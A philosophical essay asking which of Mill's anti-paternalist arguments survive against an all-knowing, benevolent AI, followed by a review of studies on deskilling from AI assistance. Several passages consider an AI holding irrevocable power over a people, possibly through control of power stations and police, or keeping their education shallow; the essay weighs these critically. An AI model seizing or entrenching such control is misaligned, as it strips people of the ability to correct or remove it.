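# Individuality, self-development and experiments in living under an all-knowing, well-meaning AI

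## Which of Mill's arguments depend on the paternalist's ignorance?

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is about how much power society may rightly hold over the individual. Mill was an English philosopher and a utilitarian, someone who judges actions and institutions by their effects on human happiness. His book remains the usual starting point for arguments against paternalism, the practice of overruling or steering people for their own good. Many of its arguments assume that the paternalist knows less about a person's life than that person does. An AI could in principle know more. If it knew everything that affects how a person's life will go, and wanted that life to go well, some of Mill's arguments would fail against it and others would still hold.

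Mill had personal reasons for caring about the pressure of opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, he fell in love in 1830 with Harriet Taylor, who was married, and kept up a by all accounts chaste friendship with her until her husband died in 1849. They married two years later, by which time the scandal had cut him off from many of his friends. *On Liberty* accordingly dwells on this pressure. Mill thought that a society could tyrannise over its members without passing any law, and that this kind of tyranny left them fewer ways of escape.

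### Harm to others and a person's own good

The book's central rule, which philosophers call the harm principle, is that society may use force or the pressure of public opinion against a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant," Mill writes. Others may reason with him, plead with him and warn him, but they may not compel him or punish him for ignoring them. Even when someone's conduct harms others, society must still ask whether interfering would do more harm than good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains. For example, someone who beats the other candidates for a place in an overcrowded profession hurts them, but Mill thinks society should let him.

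Mill's harm principle does not cover children. In a passage that reads badly now, he also excludes whole peoples whom he thought unready for free discussion and who, in his view, could only hope for a good despot. Superior knowledge alone would not let an all-knowing AI rule adults under this exception, even if they knew as little beside it as a small child knows beside a parent. Mill applies the principle to adults as soon as argument and persuasion can guide them to their own improvement, and that capacity does not depend on how much anyone else knows.

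The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* sets out three conditions for the practice that Mill opposed: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without the other's consent, and does so only because it believes the interference will make the other better off. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets are a stock example, though the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, points out that purely paternalistic laws are hard to find. The Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld a helmet law partly because injured riders might end up living at public expense, which is a reason about other people. Dworkin thought the court's reasoning dubious. Advice that a person can take or leave does not meet the three conditions, and Mill welcomes it.

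Mill's example of the unsafe bridge is a borderline case. If a man is about to step on to the bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill lets a bystander seize him and turn him back, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the bystander may only warn him, since only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing justifies the danger. An all-knowing AI would never face a mere risk, because it would know whether the planks were going to hold, and it would know the man's reasons as well as he does. This knowledge would not by itself justify turning him back, because an AI that knows of the danger in advance also has time to warn him. Mill's example does not cover a man who has understood the warning and still walks on.

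### The argument from who knows best

Mill rests his rule on utility, "in the largest sense", rather than on abstract right, so he has to show that people do better when others leave them to run their own concerns. His plainest argument for this is the epistemic one that people should choose for themselves because they know their own interests better than others do. Mill says that the most ordinary man or woman knows his or her own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can. Society has to work from general presumptions, which may be false, and which outsiders may misapply even when they are true. Others also care less. Except where there is strong personal attachment, their interest in a man's good is trifling beside his own. Mill says the strongest of all the arguments against public interference in purely personal conduct is that the public will probably get it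 wrong.

Critics attacked this argument from the start. Dworkin quotes the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, who saw no proof that most adults know their interests so well, or pursue them so steadily, that compulsion could never help them. Mill himself, when discussing government intervention, conceded "very large and conspicuous exceptions" to the maxim that people judge best for themselves. Such an argument supports only a presumption against interference, not the flat prohibition Mill wanted. Dworkin infers that the book must also contain a second argument, that being able to choose is good whether or not the person chooses wisely.

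That second line of argument appears in Mill's third chapter, on individuality, by which he means having desires, a character and a plan of life that are one's own. His target there is custom. He grants that customs are evidence of what experience has taught other people, and so have some claim to deference. He then gives three reasons why an adult should still not follow custom merely because it is custom.

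Suppose Ines, who is 28, is choosing between nursing and boat-building, and the women of her family have always nursed. Mill's first reason against simply following custom is that the family's experience may be too narrow, or the family may have misread it. Perhaps her aunts knew only one hospital in its best years, or credited nursing with a contentment that really came from living near their sisters. His second reason is that a custom may rest on a good reading of experience and still not suit Ines. Customs fit customary characters in customary circumstances, and her character or circumstances may be unusual. His third reason applies even if nursing is a good life and a good life for her. If she takes it up only because the women of her family do, she makes no choice and doesn't exercise the powers that choosing requires. Mill lists these as perception, judgment, discriminative feeling,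 mental activity and even moral preference, and he compares them to muscles, which grow stronger only with use.

The philosopher C. L. Ten, writing about the chapter on The Victorian Web, takes the third reason to be Mill's central objection to blind conformity. He also corrects the common misreading that Mill opposes custom as such. A person who weighs a customary life against the alternatives and picks it has done everything Mill asks, while a person who rejects a custom without thought has failed to choose, just like one who accepts it that way.

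### An adviser that cannot be wrong

If an AI takes the family's place, we can stipulate that it knows every fact about each person, the result of each option open to them, and what makes a life go well. It also wants people's good, and has no interest in power or in benefiting its maker. This leaves open what the AI may do with its knowledge. It could be an adviser, whose recommendations Ines can refuse, or a ruler that makes decisions and can enforce them. Mill's harm principle permits any amount of advice but forbids compelling her for her own good. Whether or not such an AI could exist, assuming one helps us find out which objections to paternalism apply only to paternalists who are ignorant or ill-intentioned.

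Ines leans towards boat-building, but the AI knows that it would give her a life scoring 70, while nursing would give her one scoring 80. The scores count everything, including how much she enjoys her days, her health and friendships, what the work itself teaches her and the good she does to others, except any value choosing may have, either through its effects on her abilities or in its own right. That value is left out because it is the matter in dispute.

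Two of Mill's three reasons don't apply to the AI's recommendation. The AI has wide experience and has interpreted it correctly. It also can't be recommending a life that suits most people but not Ines, because the 80 is a score for her in particular. Mill says that a man cannot get a coat or a pair of boots to fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that a life must be harder to fit than a coat. This is a good objection to custom but not to the AI, which knows what would suit Ines.

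Mill's image of a coat that must fit its wearer comes almost directly after his remark that a person's own way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is best in itself. He treats the thought about fit and the thought about a life being one's own as the same, but only the first depends on nobody else having the person's measurements, which an all-knowing AI would have.

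Mill's third reason does not depend on the paternalist's ignorance. If Ines becomes a nurse only because the AI told her to, she has practised neither judging nor wanting what is best, however good the advice is. Deferring to an adviser with a perfect record is hardly the same as aping one's relatives. It seems an intelligent decision, and on Ten's reading Mill demands only an intelligent decision to follow. But Ines has used her judgment only on whether the AI is reliable, not on nursing, boats or herself. Mill says that a person uses the qualities involved in choosing exactly in proportion to how much of his conduct he settles by his own judgment and feelings. Even if Ines thinks carefully before deciding at 28 to trust the AI, she will settle very little of her conduct that way if she then follows its advice for fifty years.

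This reason also applies more widely than the harm principle, which limits what other people may do to Ines. The argument about faculties gives Ines herself a reason, and it would hold even if the AI only answered her questions.

### Hayek and the all-knowing ruler

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that omniscience would defeat many more arguments for liberty than this. In *The Case for Freedom* (Foundation for Economic Education, 1960), he writes that if there were omniscient men, who knew our future wants as well as our present ones, there would be "little case for liberty". He argues that the difference between what the wisest and the most ignorant person knows is insignificant compared with all the knowledge a civilisation uses. Nobody can therefore tell beforehand who will find a better way of doing something, and the sensible policy is to leave everyone free to try. For the same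 reason, a freedom that one person in a million uses may matter more than one that everybody uses. Hayek explicitly denies that our claim to freedom comes from our liking to do particular things, or from thinking any particular freedom essential to our happiness, so without ignorance he has very little left to defend freedom with.

Hayek adds that individual liberty would itself make complete foresight impossible. That is a fair warning about assuming an all-knowing AI. To know that boat-building would give Ines a 70, the AI must know how her employers, customers and friends will use their own freedom over several decades. Anyone who agrees with Hayek will doubt that any mind could know this, but we are assuming that the AI does.

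An economist writing on Econlib (2017) admired the chapter of Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* from which these lines come, but thought that Hayek had badly overstated his point here. Even if everyone knew all our future wants, the economist argued, there would still be a strong case for freedom, because without it we would be subject to government force, and knowing exactly what we want does not make a government inclined to give it to us. This seems plainly right about governments, but it is an argument about motive, and we have already assumed that the AI means well. Hayek's argument is about knowledge and his critic's is about motive, and Mill had made both points together when he said that other people know less about a man's good than he does and care less about it. Neither point applies to an AI that knows everything and means well. Someone who doubts that any real company or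 state could build such an AI, and keep it well-meaning, has an excellent reason not to hand power to whatever they do build. But that doubt does not give Ines a reason to choose for herself if the AI were as described.

Only half of Mill's case for toleration rests on human ignorance, although Hayek also counts him, with Milton, Locke and Walter Bagehot, among the writers whose case does. Mill's chapter on free discussion argues that the censor may be mistaken, but it says at the outset that even if we were sure an opinion was false, "stifling it would be an evil still". The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Mill's moral and political philosophy illustrates this with Plato's philosopher kings, supposing them knowledgeable enough to censor all false beliefs and only those. The argument that free speech helps people find the truth gives no reason to object to such censorship. Mill's other argument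 still does, because a person who has never had to meet an objection holds even a true belief as a dogma, without knowing what justifies it. Mill had thus considered an all-knowing authority, at least over opinions, and had an argument against its censorship.

Mill also defends "experiments of living", different ways of life that people try out so that others can see what they are worth. He introduces this argument by calling diversity a good only for as long as people remain poor at seeing every side of a question. An AI that already saw every side would seem to make the argument lapse sooner, though Mill gives other reasons for variety that may still hold.

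The other argument comes from the end of the book, where Mill discusses governments that help people rather than restrain them. Even if officials would do a thing better, he thinks it often desirable that people do it themselves, as part of their own mental education, and he recommends jury service and local self-government largely on this ground. His most pressing objection is to the growth of the government's power. If the state ran the roads, the railways, the banks, the universities and the charities, everyone would look to it for everything, and the public would lose the practical experience it needs to criticise its rulers. Competence makes this objection stronger, since Mill says the evil would be greater "the more efficiently and scientifically the administrative machinery was constructed". Part of the objection's force does depend on the likelihood that officials will sink into routine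 or look after themselves, which the AI would not do, but the worry that the public will forget how to manage its own affairs does not depend on any fault in the ruler.

| Mill's argument | Does it need the paternalist to be ignorant? |
|---|---|
| People know their own feelings and circumstances best | Yes |
| People care most about their own good | No, but it needs the paternalist to care less, and the AI's goodwill answers it |
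| The experience behind a custom may be narrow or misread | Yes |
| A good custom may not suit this person | Yes |
| Only choosing exercises and develops a person's faculties | No |
| A way of life is better for being the person's own | No |
| Free discussion keeps true beliefs from becoming dogma | No |
| Experiments of living show which lives are worth copying | Yes, as Mill first states it |
| A people that leaves its affairs to the government forgets how to run them | No, and a more competent government makes it worse |

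## What did Mill say about an all-seeing, well-meaning ruler?

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), published two years after *On Liberty*, Mill discusses a ruler very like the AI we have assumed. People had long said that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a country could be sure of a good despot. Mill calls this a "most pernicious misconception" and argues that the government would be bad even with a good despot. He also thinks that for every despot who reforms an abuse, ninety-nine only create them, but his argument doesn't rely on good despots being rare.

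### Granting the ruler everything

Mill concedes that a good king could provide good laws, fair courts, light taxes and able people in every post, but he points out that this is a large concession. The king would have to be "all-seeing" as well as good. He would need correct and detailed information about every branch of government in every district, and he would have to watch over it all in the same twenty-four hours a day that a labourer has. Failing that, he would have to pick out a large number of honest officials and the few he could trust to supervise the rest. Mill doubts that anyone fit for the work would agree to do it, except to escape something intolerable and prepare for something better.

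He then sets this objection aside too. "Suppose the difficulty vanquished," he writes, and the result is one man "of superhuman mental activity" managing all the affairs of a mentally passive people. An AI would fit this description much better than a king, since it could attend to every district at once without depending on ministers' reports. Mill asks what sort of human beings could grow up under such a ruler.

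### Thinking, feeling and the habit of acting

Suppose the river in Ines's town floods every few years. The town could build a wall or move its lowest street uphill, and the ruler knows which is better. The townspeople may still discuss rivers in the abstract and send in suggestions, though Mill expects even a moderate despot to hear only suggestions from people with an established reputation. He thinks that all but a few people in a generation will take the trouble to think only if the results might be put to some practical use.

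Mill thinks such a people would keep some of their intelligence. Families would still manage their own daily business, which takes some practical ability within a narrow range. A few scholars would study science for its own sake or for its uses, officials would learn some rules of administration, and the despot might train the best minds for war. But everyone else would know about public questions only in the way that people who have never handled a tool know about carpentry.

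Mill thinks their feelings would shrink as well. "The food of feeling is action," he says, and even family affection depends on the kindnesses people freely do for one another. A man who has nothing to do for his country will not care for it. On this view, Ines's neighbours will care about the low street if they have filled sandbags there and argued over it at meetings, and will care much less if the ruler has always kept it dry. This seems too strong as a general law. Football supporters care a great deal about clubs whose results they can't change, and people go on loving relatives abroad for whom they can do almost nothing.

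Mill's narrower claim, that people who take no part in public business rarely learn to weigh any interests but their own, is easier to believe. He argues that a man on a jury or in a parish office has to set aside his private partialities when claims conflict, and works beside people with more practice at it. Where nobody has such duties, he thinks, a neighbour is only a rival, and the most a lawgiver could hope to make of the community is "a flock of sheep innocently nibbling the grass side by side". His best historical case is Athens, where he believes the popular courts and assembly raised the average citizen's intellect far above that of any other mass of people. He infers this partly from the high quality of the speeches that Athenian orators thought would persuade their audience. The speeches are good evidence of what the audience could follow, but they don't show that sitting in the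 assembly had taught people to follow it.

Mill contrasts an active type of character, which struggles against evils and tries to bend circumstances to itself, with a passive type, which puts up with them. He says most of us would rather have passive neighbours, because they get in our way less, but that all improvement in human affairs is the work of discontented people. He adds that active people are also kinder. Someone working hopefully to better himself feels goodwill towards others doing the same, while someone who wants what others have, and can't get it by his own efforts, comes to hate them for having it. Mill supports this with sweeping remarks about the envy of "Orientals", Spaniards and the French, which are prejudice and not evidence. The point would also be much weaker under an AI that supplied what people wanted, since few of them would go without while their neighbours prospered.

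Mill argues that absolute rule encourages passivity. A despot may neither fear his subjects' energy nor wish to suppress it, but his position suppresses it anyway, because nothing holds back effort so well as "the certainty of its impotence". Mill concludes that a good despot does more of this damage than a bad one. A bad despot may leave people alone once he has provided for his own pleasures, whereas a good one "insists on doing them good" by making them run their own business in a better way than they know. Mill's example is Colbert, Louis XIV's minister, whose regulations tied the main French manufactures to fixed processes. Mild rule also weakens people's will to resist. Mill thinks the Romans put up with the emperor Tiberius because nearly two generations under Augustus had left them without the spirit to rebel.

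### Humboldt and Tocqueville

Mill drew these ideas partly from two earlier writers. One was Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian scholar and statesman, whom Mill quoted in the epigraph of *On Liberty*. Humboldt held that the end of man is "the highest and most harmonious development of his powers", and that this development needs "freedom, and variety of situations". A well-meaning ruler could easily supply variety by moving Ines to a new town and a new trade every five years, and she would see far more of the world than her aunts did. But she would still lack freedom, and Humboldt thought that individual vigour and diversity came only from freedom and variety together.

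The other was the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), which Mill reviewed, Tocqueville described a new kind of despotism that he feared democratic peoples might drift into. He imagined an immense power, mild and far-sighted, that would act as a guardian and see to everyone's needs and pleasures. Unlike a parent, who prepares children for adulthood, it would try to keep people in childhood for good. He also compared its subjects to a flock and the government to their shepherd.

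Tocqueville's subjects console themselves for being under a guardian with the thought that they elected it. People might likewise vote an AI into power. Mill accepts that free nations have sometimes given one person absolute power in an emergency, but he excuses this only for a limited time, and only if the dictator uses all of his power to remove whatever keeps the nation from being free, as Solon did in Athens. In *On Liberty* he similarly denies that anyone can bind himself by selling himself into slavery. We respect a person's voluntary choices out of regard for his liberty, and by selling himself he would give up all his later choices. The principle of freedom, Mill says, cannot require that a man should be "free not to be free". By the same reasoning, a vote could not justify giving an AI permanent and irrevocable power over a people, although it might justify an arrangement that the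 people could end.

### A despot who holds his power in reserve

Mill thinks a despot could avoid most of these evils by no longer ruling like one. He could allow a free press, let towns manage their own affairs, and even consult a freely chosen national council, while keeping the power to tax and the final say over laws and their execution. Ines's town could then argue about its wall and build it. Mill agrees that this would remove a considerable part of the harm, because people would again have a use for their political abilities and would form opinions that didn't merely echo the government's.

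Those opinions will sometimes go against the ruler. If the majority opposes him and he gives way, he has become a constitutional king. If he doesn't, he must either put the opposition down or live with a lasting quarrel between himself and the nation, which Mill thinks can end only when the ruler submits or is replaced. However much liberty the people enjoyed, they could never forget that they held it only "on sufferance", that the ruler might lawfully take it back at any moment, and that in law they were slaves, "though of a prudent, or indulgent, master".

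This argument applies to an AI, and in one respect the AI's subjects would be worse off than the king's. Mill can be confident that the king will lose the quarrel because a nation is stronger than one man. A people might not be stronger than an AI that ran its power stations and its police, so the AI might never have to give way, and they could hold their liberty on sufferance for as long as the AI lasted. On the other hand, Mill's subjects have reason to worry about their master's temper or his heir, whereas the AI we have assumed would step in only when doing so was good for them. Mill doesn't say whether sufferance would still be an evil if people knew that the power above them would never be misused, and philosophers have since argued about this at length.

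### Why real education leads people to demand control

A well-meaning despot would surely educate his people, and Mill says this would be the best excuse for his despotism. But Mill also thinks that any education that aims to make people more than machines will eventually lead them to claim control of their own actions. His example is the leaders of eighteenth-century French philosophy, who were taught by Jesuits. Even that education was real enough to make them want freedom. Using a faculty makes people want to use it more freely, so a ruler who teaches his people to think also prepares them to live without his rule.

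If this is true, an all-knowing, well-meaning AI would know it before it began educating anyone. It could educate people properly and expect them to ask for its power, or it could keep their education shallow enough that they never asked. Keeping their education shallow would be a strange choice for an AI that cared about them.

The Jesuits' pupils are weak evidence for such a general law, though, and their teachers were not infallible. Ines might be well educated, understand flood engineering, and still conclude that the AI should decide about the wall, much as one surgeon lets another operate on her. She would not be demanding control, and it's hard to call her education a failure. Mill could reply that a surgeon who hands over one operation goes on performing others. People who left every public question to the AI would have given up the practice that made their judgment worth anything,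 and the next generation might have no engineers able to tell whether to trust the AI.

### What carries over to an AI

Mill's argument in *Considerations* is about collective affairs. His despot controls the laws, taxes and appointments but leaves people their daily family business, which he thinks keeps some intelligence alive among them. An AI that also decided Ines's trade, whom she married and how she raised her children would leave her even less to practise her judgement on than Mill's subjects have. But an AI that only advised her would not be a despot. She could still act on her own conclusions, so her thinking would not be useless in the way Mill describes, although she might not bother to think when she could get a better answer by asking.

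Mill's warnings of decline and conquest apply less well to an AI. He says that a people under a good despot sinks within a few generations, and that a stronger despot or a free and vigorous neighbour may then overrun it. In his example, Augustus harms the Romans by leaving them to Tiberius. These warnings assume a ruler who dies or can lose a war, and an AI might do neither. Someone who suspects that a good AI would eventually go wrong, or that its makers would tamper with it, can still use Mill's warning, because a people that had lost the habit of resisting would be helpless when that happened. This is a strong practical reason not to create such a ruler, but it depends on the AI ceasing to be the all-knowing, well-meaning ruler we described.

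Mill's argument about safety fails against an all-knowing, well-meaning AI for the same reason that his remarks about who knows best did. He holds that each person is the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests, even when rulers are not wicked. He thinks the Parliament of his day wished the working classes well and, if anything, gave to them too freely. Yet he says hardly a leading member of either House doubted that employers were right about strikes, because Parliament never looked at any question from a working man's point of view. An all-knowing AI would know how a strike looked to the strikers, and if it wanted their good, it would give their view its proper weight.

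Mill's central claim is that reformers who long for a strong ruler leave out the main element of good government, "the improvement of the people themselves". This claim doesn't depend on any fault in the ruler, but a defender of the AI will reject it. Such a defender may ask what is wrong with Ines's neighbours knowing as little about flood defences as most of us know about sewers, if they are healthy, friendly and secure. In *Considerations* Mill answers mostly by pointing to further results such as selfishness, envy, stagnation and conquest. Setting aside the results that an AI could prevent, he has to rely on the thought that an active, reflective person is better off than a passive one with the same comforts. His argument also requires that people's abilities weaken when somebody else manages their affairs well. His only evidence for this was his reading of history, but we now have some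 experiments.

### Children and "backward states of society"

Mill thought despotism was sometimes legitimate. In *On Liberty* he makes an exception for children and "backward states of society", and he allows despotism over such societies as long as the ruler aims at their improvement and achieves it. He regards them as still in their "nonage", an old legal word for childhood. An AI could not bring adults under this exception merely by knowing more than they do, but there is a better argument for including them.

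The relative reading starts from the way Mill ranks societies. In *Considerations* he places them on a scale that begins "very little above the highest of the beasts", and he expects the scale to extend far beyond the most advanced nations of his time. If people high on the scale could rightly rule those far below them, then a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could rightly rule Ines, since it would stand further above her than Mill thought he stood above any people on earth. On this reading, people are in their nonage whenever they are far enough below somebody else.

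The text does not support this reading. Mill's test is whether people are "capable of being improved by free and equal discussion", and he says that every nation he is concerned with reached this point long ago. Ines can follow a reason and act on it, so she still passes the test when a cleverer being arrives. Her discussion with a superintelligence could be equal if Mill means, as is more plausible, that each side may speak, object and remain unconvinced. If he had meant equality of intellect, his principle would not have protected a ploughman from interference by someone as educated as Mill, and it plainly does. He objects, for example, to limiting the number of beer-houses to keep temptation away from workers, because this treats the labouring classes "as children or savages". He would accept such treatment only after every effort to educate them for freedom had failed.

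The exception also gives a ruler only temporary power. Mill compares the government of such peoples to leading-strings, the reins parents once used to hold up a child learning to walk, and accepts them only as a way of training a people "to walk alone". He faults the ancient rulers of Egypt and China for bringing their peoples to a certain point and leaving them without the mental liberty they needed to go further. A parent's authority ends when the child grows up. If Ines counted as a child because she knew far less than the AI, she would never grow up, and the AI could never finish the training that alone would entitle it to rule her.

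Someone must still decide who passes an absolute test. Antal Szerletics, in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, points out that the capacity to decide for oneself varies with the situation and comes in degrees, so any line is partly arbitrary. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg used a sliding scale, on which the standard for letting people's risky choices stand can vary with the size and likelihood of the harm. An AI using such a scale might find Ines competent to choose her lunch but not her career, and might raise the standard whenever it saw more at stake. Szerletics doubts that Mill would agree. Mill asks only for a "tolerable amount of common sense and experience" and does not treat a foolish choice as evidence of incapacity. He also attacked the lunacy hearings of his day, in which juries took any oddity in a person's habits as a sign of madness. An AI would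 make the same mistake if it concluded from Ines's preference for boats that she could not judge for herself.

Mill also applied the exception to his own time. He had worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, and in the last chapter of *Considerations* he uses the same reasoning to defend British rule over India. He writes that a more civilised people ought to be able to provide its dependency with a constant supply of good despots, protected from overthrow by "irresistible force". This arrangement is closer to rule by an AI than the king in his third chapter is, because no rival can conquer it and a good ruler need not be followed by a bad one.

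Mill did not expect anyone to realise this ideal, mostly because rulers are ignorant or self-interested. He says that foreign rulers do not feel with the people and learn slowly what a native knows by instinct, and that English settlers think the people of the country "mere dirt under their feet" and have the ear of the public at home. An all-knowing, well-meaning AI would have none of these faults. But Mill had already made a mistake in judging that the people of India had not yet reached the stage at which liberty applies. He describes Hindu parents who would distrust a government school that taught the Bible, whatever the government promised, and remarks that English Protestants and Irish Catholics would be just as wary of each other's schools. The parents were reasoning in the same way, yet Mill thought England fit to govern itself and India not. Indians had no say in this judgment, which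 was made by the country that ruled them. An all-knowing AI that applied Mill's test honestly would find that the people of India passed it in 1861, and that Ines and almost every other adult alive pass it now.

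## Do people's faculties weaken when someone else chooses well for them?

Mill's claim that people develop their faculties only by choosing could hold even if the paternalist knew everything. It is a claim about how human beings work, and the only support Mill offers for it is his comparison with muscles. That comparison contains several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

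Mill's most basic claim is that choosing uses certain powers. A man who picks his own plan of life needs observation to see, judgement to foresee, activity to gather what he needs for the decision, discrimination to decide, and then firmness and self-control to hold to it. Mill also claims that these powers grow with use and weaken without it. He thinks adopting an opinion whose grounds don't convince us tends to weaken our reason, and that people who only ask what is usual end up with their capacities "withered and starved". To count against an AI that chooses well, the argument must also claim that nothing else trains these powers as well as choosing does. Otherwise the AI could make people's decisions for them and keep these powers strong in some other way.

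Choosing surely uses the powers on Mill's list, but some choices are much larger than others. If the AI tells Ines to become a nurse and she does, she will still have to decide which patient to see first on every shift, notice that an old man is quieter than he was that morning, and keep her temper with a surgeon. She may use more perception, judgement and self-control as a nurse than she would have building boats. So the harm depends on how much the AI decides. If it only picks her trade, she loses one large decision, but if it also tells her which patient to see first, she loses nearly all of them.

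### Practising with the answers to hand

Researchers can now test whether people learn less when something else does their thinking, because AI systems let people finish a task without the effort it used to take. In the usual experiment, researchers give some people an AI for a while, take it away, and compare them with people who never had it.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The researchers randomly assigned each of about fifty classes to one of three ways of practising maths over four ninety-minute sessions. Some students had a chatbot built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which would answer whatever they asked. Others had a tutoring version, which held the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and gave hints but not answers. The rest had only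 their textbooks and notes. Each session ended with an exam, taken without help, on problems much like those the students had just practised.

During practice, the chatbot students scored 48% higher than the textbook students, and the tutored students scored 127% higher. In the exam, the tutored students did about as well as the textbook students, but the chatbot students did 17% worse, scoring roughly 0.27 out of 1 compared with 0.32. The chatbot students did not think they had learned less.

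This chatbot was a poor stand-in for an all-knowing AI. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. They still attribute the students' lower exam scores more to using it as a crutch than to its mistakes, because its logical errors on a practice problem made little difference to how students did on the matching exam problem. But their figures are weaker evidence for Mill's view than this explanation suggests. For a problem the chatbot always got right, the estimated loss in the exam was 0.035 out of 1, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no loss.

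Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested something closer to an adviser that cannot be wrong. They recruited American adults online to solve fraction problems and gave their AI the solutions in advance, so anyone who typed "answer?" could get the right one. After a dozen problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. In the final sample of 305 people, those who had had the AI solved 57% of these last problems, while those who had worked without it solved 74%, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations. The people who had had the AI also skipped more problems, 20% against 11%.

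Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison. They had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weaker solvers from the group without the AI, but weaker solvers who had the AI could pass by copying its answers. In a second experiment, with 585 people, they screened everyone with a short test beforehand. The gap on the last problems shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant.

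In the second group with the AI, 61% reported using it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the last problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people who had worked without the AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the two kinds of user may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on the test beforehand.

These effects are real, but "weaken" seems the wrong word for them. Adults who learned fractions at school can hardly lose the ability in fifteen minutes. The people without the AI probably did better because they had just warmed up on a dozen problems and the others had not. Liu and colleagues also think that the AI got people used to immediate answers, so they gave up sooner when they had to struggle. This would interest Mill more, because persistence is close to the firmness on his list, but of their findings, the drop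 in persistence has the least support from their better-controlled experiment.

People learning something new have more to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. The developers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. The assistant did not make developers significantly faster at the tasks.

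Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of everyone's screens. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that twelve people relied on the AI to write or repair their code, in groups that averaged below 40%. Another twelve used it to understand what they were doing, in groups that averaged 65% or more. The highest scorers, at 86%, were two people who let the AI write the code and then questioned it about what it had written. Two people are too few to prove much, but they did what an intelligent person might do with advice from an all-knowing AI, which is to take it and then keep asking why. Mill objects to adopting an opinion when its grounds are not conclusive to one's own reason, and someone who has examined the grounds until they are conclusive has met that objection.

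Other researchers have found the same pattern. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to the entry lists of two contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results fit the view that the qualifying rounds let in people who use AI alongside their practice and keep out people who use it instead of practising. The data are observational, so they cannot show that AI caused the difference. Still, two programmers can produce the same work with AI and differ greatly in what they could do alone, which makes it harder to judge people's abilities by their results.

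### Losing a skill one already has

School students and junior programmers are still learning their skills, but Ines is 28 and has been making decisions for years, so the question for her is whether she would lose an ability she already has. The best evidence concerns endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that had started using an AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez (2026) gives the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. In 1,443 examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of those before the AI arrived and 22.4% of those afterwards. The uncertainty range for this fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so something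 else may have changed between the two periods, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal to follow up rather than proof.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and fell to 36.3% afterwards, which was no real change from the starting rate once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. Individually, six of the thirteen doctors got worse, five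 got better and two stayed the same.

The trial could have missed a modest loss, particularly among the less experienced doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. It also had no comparison group, so ordinary improvement with experience might have hidden some decline. The result is still fairly informative for the experienced doctors. The Polish doctors' odds of finding a growth fell by about 31%, while the Norwegian figures are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a small rise. The comparison is rough because the two teams counted different growths. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which doctors' unaided detection held up after AI was introduced.

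Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the timing explains the disagreement. The Polish team measured how doctors did without the AI while they were still using it for other patients. The Norwegians measured them after the AI had gone, by which time any loss might have worn off. That would fit the comparison with muscles, since a leg that has been in plaster recovers with walking. It would be little comfort to Ines, because the AI we have assumed has no reason to leave. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI and may have paid it little attention, and so kept practising their own skills.

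### From fractions to how to live

All these studies measure particular skills that have right answers, over periods that run from a quarter of an hour to a few years. The tests also stay close to the practice, since the Turkish exam questions were designed to resemble the practice questions, and Shen and Tamkin's quiz covered ideas that the developers had used minutes before. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns that experiments can observe people learning, but only in modest numbers, whereas records of everyday AI use cover huge numbers of people but show only what they got done. It does not claim that AI has been shown to erode learning at large. A 2026 meta-analysis of AI in universities, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant sign that longer courses of use had different effects from shorter ones, but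 any university course is short compared with fifty years of taking advice.

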